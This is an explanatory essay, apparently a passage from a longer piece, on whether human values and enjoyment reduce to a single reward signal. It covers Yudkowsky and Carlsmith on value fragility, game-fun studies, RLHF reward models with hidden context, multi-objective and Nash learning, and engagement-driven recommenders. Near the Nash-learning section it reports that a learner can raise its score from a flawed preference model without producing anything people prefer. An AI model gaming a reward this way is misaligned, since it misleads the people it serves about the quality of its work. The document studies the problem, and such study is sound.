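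*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes a mind that has almost every human value except boredom, so it finds a single excellent experience and replays it forever. For the woman, this might be an evening with the best puzzle, the funniest dinner and the most thrilling ride. The same friend would tell the same joke at 8:40 every night, and she would laugh as hard as she did the first time.

Yudkowsky uses the case to argue that human values have several dimensions, and that losing even one could make the future almost worthless. He also denies that every intelligent being would get bored. *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) grants that any such being has a reason to try new things, but only while it expects to find something better. Suppose the woman's favorite kind of evening is worth 10 to her. A new kind is worth 7 on average, with a 1 in 100 chance of being worth 12, so she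 should expect to lose 3 tonight by trying it. If she has 1,000 evenings left, the chance of finding a better favorite is worth about 0.01 × 2 × 999, or 20, so she should try it. If she has 100 left, that chance is worth only about 2, so she should repeat her favorite. Yudkowsky thinks people want novelty even when this kind of calculation favors repeating a favorite.

Yudkowsky suggests that people want novelty that gives them something to learn. Changing the color of a few pixels wouldn't make an endlessly repeated level of Super Mario Brothers interesting, and nobody needs variety in breathing. His idea is close to Schmidhuber's learning progress, but he offers it as something worth having, not as an explanation of all fun.

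A hedonist can reply that the repeated evening is dull only to someone watching it. The woman never gets bored, so each evening is as pleasant as the first, and a reader who finds the idea horrible may be imagining a boredom she doesn't feel. One commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* sees no reason not to collapse into "orgasmium", a state of pure bliss, after meeting any obligations to others. Another points out that some people play Mario Kart thousands of times and still have a lot of fun. Alwood's pluralist hedonism doesn't avoid the repetition either, because the evening could contain plenty of every kind of pleasantness.

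*Against Against Boredom* answers a proposal to edit boredom out of human life. It describes a toy moral theory in which an agent tries to keep as many future states as possible within reach. Someone stuck in one evening can reach very few. But this theory, which resembles the empowerment reward for curious machines, counts options whether or not anybody enjoys them, so a hedonist has no reason to accept it.

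The example is therefore unlikely to persuade a hedonist that the repeated evening would be bad, but it is better evidence about what people want. Many people don't want the repeated evening even when promised they would enjoy every minute. If a single reward signal trained them, it produced people who would turn down an endless supply of reward. However, these are only reactions to an imaginary case, and they differ from person to person.

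### How much one missing value matters

In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the stronger claim that getting human values slightly wrong would ruin the future. The best argument he has found for it is about extreme optimization, which means searching a vast range of possibilities for whatever scores highest. Two ways of scoring can match on ordinary options but differ completely on extreme ones.

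Suppose the woman wants balance, so she scores an evening by whichever is smaller, its challenge or its company. A machine that plans her evenings scores them by the sum of the two. Both would rank an evening with 5 units of each first, one with 3 units of one and 4 of the other second, and one with 2 units of each third. But if the machine becomes powerful enough to arrange an evening with 100 units of challenge and no company, it will score that evening 100, while she will score it 0.

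Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because it still needs an account of when the two scores would diverge. Some errors do little harm even under extreme optimization. Suppose the woman is happy to trade challenge for company, and a unit of company is worth 1.1 units of challenge to her. If the machine wrongly rates challenge higher and has 100 units to hand out, it will make them all challenge. She gets a value of 100 when she could have had 110, a loss of about 9 percent. The damage depends on both the size of the error and whether one good can make up for another.

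Carlsmith also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who noted that Yudkowsky's examples of small differences in values are of a rather specific kind. Each removes something major, such as boredom, contact with reality or consciousness. Some people, including friends of Carlsmith, endorse endless bliss. If every small difference in values were disastrous, Yudkowsky would have to regard the future these friends want as nearly worthless. Even hedonists might split into groups with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure, each unimpressed by the others' perfect universe. People might come to agree after enough thought, but Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended this hope.

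Human values can be complex without being fragile. A person may want friendship, discovery and thrills for their own sakes, even if losing one would make her life only somewhat worse.

### From signal to value

A single reward signal doesn't imply a single ultimate value without another premise. That premise might be that pleasure is a command to get more of itself, as Barlassina and Hayward think, or that people work out what the signal is and decide to pursue it. A committed hedonist may do the second, but she is then acting on a belief about what matters that her training didn't force on her.

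The variety of human values is little evidence against a single reward signal, because a person who values many things could have learned to want them all through one signal with many sources.

If one signal trained all of a person's desires, she would be unlikely to want something that had never affected that signal, directly or through its connection with something else. The signal would limit what she could come to value, but it would not itself be what she valued. Facts about the signal alone cannot settle whether the things she values are good.

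## Modelling enjoyment and human values in learned systems

A system that learns what a person enjoys cannot observe the reward signal that trained them, if there is one. It usually combines their ratings and choices into a single score. How much information this loses depends on what the system compares.

### Rating games before playing them

For simple board games, a single score loses little information about fun. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 246 people how much fun they expected various games to be. The 121 games were variations on tic-tac-toe, and almost all were new to the participants, who read the rules but didn't play. They gave the highest rating to a game on a five-by-five board in which the first player to get three in a row loses.

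To predict the ratings, the researchers simulated matches of each game between two copies of a novice who looks only one move ahead. From these matches they measured how balanced the game was, how much a player gained by thinking instead of moving at random, and how long the game lasted. A formula combining the three measures accounted for 57 percent of the variation in the games' average ratings. Because participants disagreed with one another, the researchers estimated that no formula could explain more than about 60 percent.

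The ratings were also somewhat related to behavior. In a separate experiment where players could offer each other a draw, players were more willing to refuse and play on if people had rated the game as fun, even when their chances were slightly worse. But there were only 142 offers, and this part of the analysis was exploratory.

All 121 games involve placing pieces on a grid, so the study doesn't cover pleasures such as thrills or joking with friends. It shows that one number can rank games of one type, which is much easier than ranking a board game against a roller coaster. People also rated the games before playing them, so the ratings are only expectations.

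In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models rate the same games for fun and for fairness, meaning how likely each side was to win. Each model rated every game 20 times. Models that gave a number straight away matched people's ratings poorly, while models that first reasoned in writing usually did better.

As OpenAI's models became more capable, their ratings of how fair games were moved closer to people's ratings and then further away. The model o3 matched people's ratings almost as closely as people's disagreements with one another allowed. GPT-5, a later model from 2025, matched them less well, but its ratings were closer to the results of perfect play, which the researchers could calculate or estimate for 78 of the games. Those results accounted for 62 percent of the variation in people's ratings, 71 percent in o3's and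 82 percent in GPT-5's. GPT-5 was therefore less useful than o3 for predicting how fair a beginner would think a game was.

Ratings of fun can't be checked against perfect play, and newer models' ratings weren't consistently closer to people's. Collins and colleagues let people and models use their own definitions of fun. In the six models whose written reasoning was available, nearly every answer mentioned challenge and strategic depth, but the share that considered balance ranged from 48 to 86 percent across models, and the share that considered length from 53 to 91 percent. Two models could give different scores because they used different factors or because they weighted the same factors differently, and it was impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

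A fun score also helps explain which games people invent. After rating eleven games, 484 participants each designed one they would find fun. In *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process*, Collins, Todd and colleagues (2025) described these inventions better when they considered the simulated novice's fun score as well as each game's resemblance to those its inventor had just seen. The invented games also tended to score higher than the original 121. This is early evidence about what inventors aim for, but the scores come from a simulation, not from people who played the new games.

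### One score for many goals

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, studied games with much more varied goals. They showed people a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys, asked each person to invent a game with a way of keeping score, and collected 98 games. In one, the player throws a ball at a wall and catches it, and in another, the player stacks blocks of different shapes in a set order.

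The researchers translated each game into a short program that converts a record of play into points, so every game has its own reward function. A catch earns 1 point in the wall game and a correct stack earns 10 in the block game, but that doesn't mean a stack is ten times as much fun as a catch.

To compare games, Davidson and colleagues described each game's program by 89 features, such as its size and whether any part is redundant. They combined these features into a single "fitness" score, a weighted sum, and set the weights so that people's games scored higher than copies with part of the program randomly replaced. The training used no ratings of fun, but when 100 other people judged a mixture of human and computer-generated games, they found the higher-scoring ones more fun to play and easier to understand.

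Raters also found the higher-scoring games less creative and less difficult. Davidson and colleagues think the score is highest for the most typical games, so a program that simply maximized it would probably keep suggesting games about throwing balls into bins. To get variety, they used a search procedure that sorts games into categories, defined by features they chose, and keeps the best game it finds in each. The system produced variety only because they added it separately, which is a small example of Yudkowsky's point that maximizing one ingredient of a good life can lose the others.

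The fitness score was also a poor guide to how fun people would find unfamiliar kinds of game. In one computer-generated example, each ball in a bin earns 40 points multiplied by the number of credit cards or CDs in the bin. This game scored 36.9, slightly above the block-stacking game's 36.5. But when computer-generated games came from categories that no participant had used, people generally found them less fun than the participants' own games.

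### How comparisons become a reward

Many systems, including chatbots, learn from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers and pick the one they prefer. A reward model learns to score each answer in a way that fits these choices, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that score highly.

Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two rewards into the probability that a person prefers option a to option b:

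P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Here r is the reward and exp is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The choices used to train a reward model don't include people's reasons. One person may prefer an answer because it is accurate and another because it is kind, and both choices raise the same reward score. *LEMUR* (2026) objects to standard reward models because they can merge distinct criteria in this way.

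Reasons can also get lost when all the choices come from one person. Suppose a system picks either a restful film or a hard game for the woman's evenings. She is tired on 6 evenings in 10 and lively on the other 4, and her mood determines what each activity is worth to her:

| | Tired (6 in 10) | Lively (4 in 10) | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restful film | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Hard game | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |

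If she always picks whatever is worth more to her that evening, she picks the film 60 percent of the time. A reward model that doesn't take her mood as an input fits these choices by scoring the film higher than the game by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A system that maximizes this reward will put on the film every night, which is worth 0.6 to her on average, whereas the game every night would be worth 2.0. The mistake arises because each choice counts equally in the fit, whether the game led by 5 or the film led by 1.

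Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call something like her mood "hidden context", because it affects her choices but the reward model doesn't receive it. They prove that with hidden context, comparisons don't always determine which option is worth more on average. For example, suppose the game were worth only 1.2 on lively evenings. Its average would be 0.48, so the film would be the better single choice for all nights. But she would make the same choices as before, so no method could distinguish the two cases using only those choices.

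They also prove that if people compare all pairs of options equally often, the learned rewards rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The order of two options can therefore depend on what else is on the list. Suppose the system adds the game's sequel, which she always likes a little less than the original. The film still wins 60 percent of its comparisons with either game. The original wins 40 percent against the film and all of them against the sequel, an average of 70 percent. The original now ranks above the film, although her preferences between the two have not changed.

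Hidden context doesn't always cause a mistake. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people choose less consistently when two options are close in value. If the woman chose this way, with the values in the table, she would pick the film on 73 percent of tired evenings and the game on 99 percent of lively ones. The game would win 56 percent of all comparisons, so the reward model would correctly rank it first. The model gets the ranking wrong only because she picks the film so reliably when it is slightly better.

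Siththaranjan and colleagues found a similar problem in data for training chatbots. In half of the comparisons, people had picked the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both halves, without labels showing which criterion each person had used, scored the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of prompts designed to draw harmful answers out of a chatbot. Training on the harmlessness half alone reduced this to 4 percent, but left the model no better than chance at identifying helpful answers to ordinary questions.

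### Telling the system about her mood

The woman's system can still use a single number as its reward if the reward model also receives her mood as an input. The model can then learn that the film is better when she is tired and the game is better when she is lively. Following that rule gives an average reward of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 per evening, more than choosing either activity every night.

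Her mood is hard to find out. She could report it, or the system could infer it from the time and what she has done that day, which means collecting more data about her. Many other things matter too. Ten yes-or-no facts about an evening have 1,024 possible combinations, so most will never occur in her data, and the model has to extrapolate from similar evenings.

Knowing her mood also doesn't reveal how much better one activity is than the other, which matters if she has to book on Monday for Friday. The time she takes to choose may help. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a reward model can't always adapt to a new kind of person from yes-or-no choices alone, but that adding response times solves this. The proof uses a standard decision model, which assumes that people choose faster when the gap in reward is larger. With the paper's settings,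 choices with a gap of 1 take more than twice as long, on average, as choices with a gap of 5. Real people may also be slow because they are reading carefully or have been interrupted.

How much one person's preferences vary is uncertain. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot answers and repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons, but in only 17 of the 29 where they had first called it slightly better. Someone who favors one answer 80 percent of the time, independently each day, would agree with herself 68 percent of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The woman choosing between the film and the game would agree with herself only 52 percent of the time.

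People can rate the same thing inconsistently even when their wishes haven't changed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases where the same person rated an identical answer more than once. One person gave a neutral reply about Kanye West 87 once and 54 another time. The paper attributes only one case, about 2 percent, to a genuinely unstable preference. Knowing someone's mood can't correct a rating they more or less made up on the spot.

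### Keeping more than one number

Developers often have no record of the context, so some have tried to keep more information in the reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible rewards, and used them to detect that the combined data mixed two standards. When the researchers scored each answer by the low end of its range, the share of trick prompts on which the harmful answer scored higher fell from 25 to 13 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent.

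More recent models can represent distributions with several peaks. In an example from *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), 100 scores for one answer fell into several separate clusters, whereas an ordinary reward model gave a single score. The example is an illustration, not a test. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns how the distribution of preferences changes with the situation. Its method predicted choices in new situations more accurately than the four methods it was compared with.

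A range can show that the woman's system is missing something, but not which evenings are for the game. Someone also has to decide how to use the range. Scoring each option by its low end is sensible when some answers are dangerous, but the film and the game are each worth 0 on the wrong evening, so that rule gives no reason to choose either.

A vector reward scores each good separately. *LEMUR* learns a reward model for each objective from feedback on that objective, and *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents human values as a list of rewards, one for each value. Learning separate rewards takes more feedback than learning a single overall preference, and someone still has to decide how much weight each reward gets before the system can choose.

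In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), the user sets the weight of each objective by putting percentages in the prompt, such as 60 percent for one and 40 percent for another, and a single model handles every combination. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) also lets the user choose the weights, because retraining a model for every possible set would be impractical. It blends several models, each trained for one objective, as they generate an output, so a developer has to train and keep all of them.

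*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) uses an algorithm to change the weights on different objectives during training. Its models did better across the objectives than models trained with fixed weights, and needed fewer training steps. But the algorithm picks weights that help it find good compromises, so the weights may not match anyone's view of what matters.

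Percentage weights are hard to interpret because their effect depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose challenge scores run from 0 to 10 and company scores from 0 to 100, and the woman asks for 60 percent challenge and 40 percent company. An excellent puzzle with a challenge score of 8 then contributes 4.8 points, while a dull conversation with a company score of 20 contributes 8. A developer can put the scores on comparable scales first, but deciding what counts as comparable is another way of setting the weights. The woman's weights may also differ between tired and lively evenings, much as hunger and thirst change the weights in the Reward Bases model, so the system still needs information about her mood.

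A system can also learn what to do without a numerical reward. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes Nash learning, which uses a model that estimates how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer one of two options to the other. The system then looks for a way of choosing that no other beats more than half the time. This allows for preferences that go in a circle, which no set of rewards can represent.

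Suppose people prefer the roller coaster to the puzzle, the puzzle to the jokes, and the jokes to the coaster, each by 70 percent to 30. Any fixed choice loses to one of the others, so the best plan is to pick each a third of the time. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that Nash learning has to randomize whenever no option wins a majority against every other. Randomizing may be welcome when planning an evening, but it would be strange in a system that gives medical advice.

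Nash learning would still choose the film over the game every night, because the film wins 60 percent of the comparisons. Adding the sequel would at least make no difference, because the film beats that too. A learner that doesn't use a reward number can also still exploit mistakes in the model of people's preferences. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) notes that a learner can raise its score with such a model without producing anything people like better.

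### When people differ from one another

Suppose ten friends make the comparisons instead of one woman. Six always prefer the film, which is worth 1 to each, and the other four always prefer the game, which is worth 5 to each. The pooled choices again favor the film by 60 percent to 40. A reward model trained without a record of who made each choice can't distinguish ten people with settled tastes from one person whose mood changes. The difference matters because a system needs information about mood to serve the woman and about identity to serve the friends.

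Knowing who the friends are is enough only if they can spend the evening separately. If they have to do something together, they must choose between the film, which most of them prefer, and the game, which has the higher average worth. Averaging also requires assuming that a unit of enjoyment means the same for everyone. The woman can compare her tired and lively evenings from memory, but nobody can compare two friends' enjoyment that way, because nobody has experienced both.

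People seem to disagree about fun. Collins and colleagues found that people's ratings of fun generally varied more than their ratings of fairness. For one game, the ratings of fun fell into two clusters, a pattern that most of the language models missed. Davidson and colleagues' evaluators also agreed only weakly with one another, and the researchers suggest fitting versions of their fitness score to individuals.

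*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a single shared reward model averages over conflicting preferences and favours the majority. Its method further trains the reward model on each user's past comparisons and outperformed earlier methods, but it needs a history for every user. *MiCRo* (2025) instead learns several reward functions, one for each subgroup of people, and weights them according to the prompt. This requires less information about individuals, though a subgroup's reward function will fit some of its members badly.

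Following the majority's mild preferences can seriously harm other people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and prefer answers that don't mention a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, while the students who need the grant may never hear of it.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooled comparisons produce a score that depends on how developers sampled and combined them, rather than a neutral "human preference", and training a chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, has the same problem. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that under some conditions the best single policy maximizes the average reward across types of people. Finding that policy may require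 knowing who gave each answer, which developers often don't.

People may also have a reason to lie about their preferences. If the ten friends compare the film, the game and its sequel, the game comes first by Borda count, as it did for the woman. But the six who love films could return the film to first place by pretending to prefer the sequel to the original game.

### What engagement captures and misses

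Recommender systems, which select the posts and videos people see, typically learn from engagement, such as clicks, likes and time spent. People produce this data constantly and without extra effort. Engagement also often goes with enjoyment, since someone who plays another round of a game when nothing depends on it is probably having fun.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) uses a mathematical model to examine when it is safe to infer that longer sessions mean happier users. It treats a user as two decision makers, one impulsive and one that looks ahead. The inference is reasonable if only the forward-looking one decides. If the impulsive one sometimes takes over, a session can continue after it has stopped being worthwhile, as when someone is still on their phone at two in the morning. A user might also avoid a game they would enjoy for ten minutes because they know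 they wouldn't stop then.

Time spent can be a misleading measure of value even when people don't choose impulsively. Suppose a person can watch either twenty short clips, each worth 1 more to her than whatever else she would be doing, or five better ones, each worth 6 more. The five are worth more in total (30 versus 20), but a system that maximizes viewing time will offer the twenty.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that put the newest first. The ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users also didn't prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected. Stanford University (2026) describes a study of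 X (formerly Twitter) in which people were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with, so their feeds drifted away from what they valued.

Preferring a tweet or agreeing with it is not the same as enjoying it. An experiment described by Northwestern University (2026) comes closer to measuring enjoyment, because participants reported every week on their experience of the platform. Over two months, the researchers compared an engagement-based feed, a newest-first feed, and one they had designed to reduce the influence of extreme users. Their feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform about as much, which suggests that toxic posts had not contributed much to their enjoyment.

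Engagement alone doesn't show how satisfied viewers are, so *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) adds a short questionnaire to a video service. Very few viewers answer, so the system still has to infer most people's satisfaction from their behavior. The questionnaire also asks only about the current video, so it can't detect effects such as loneliness, which may take months to appear.
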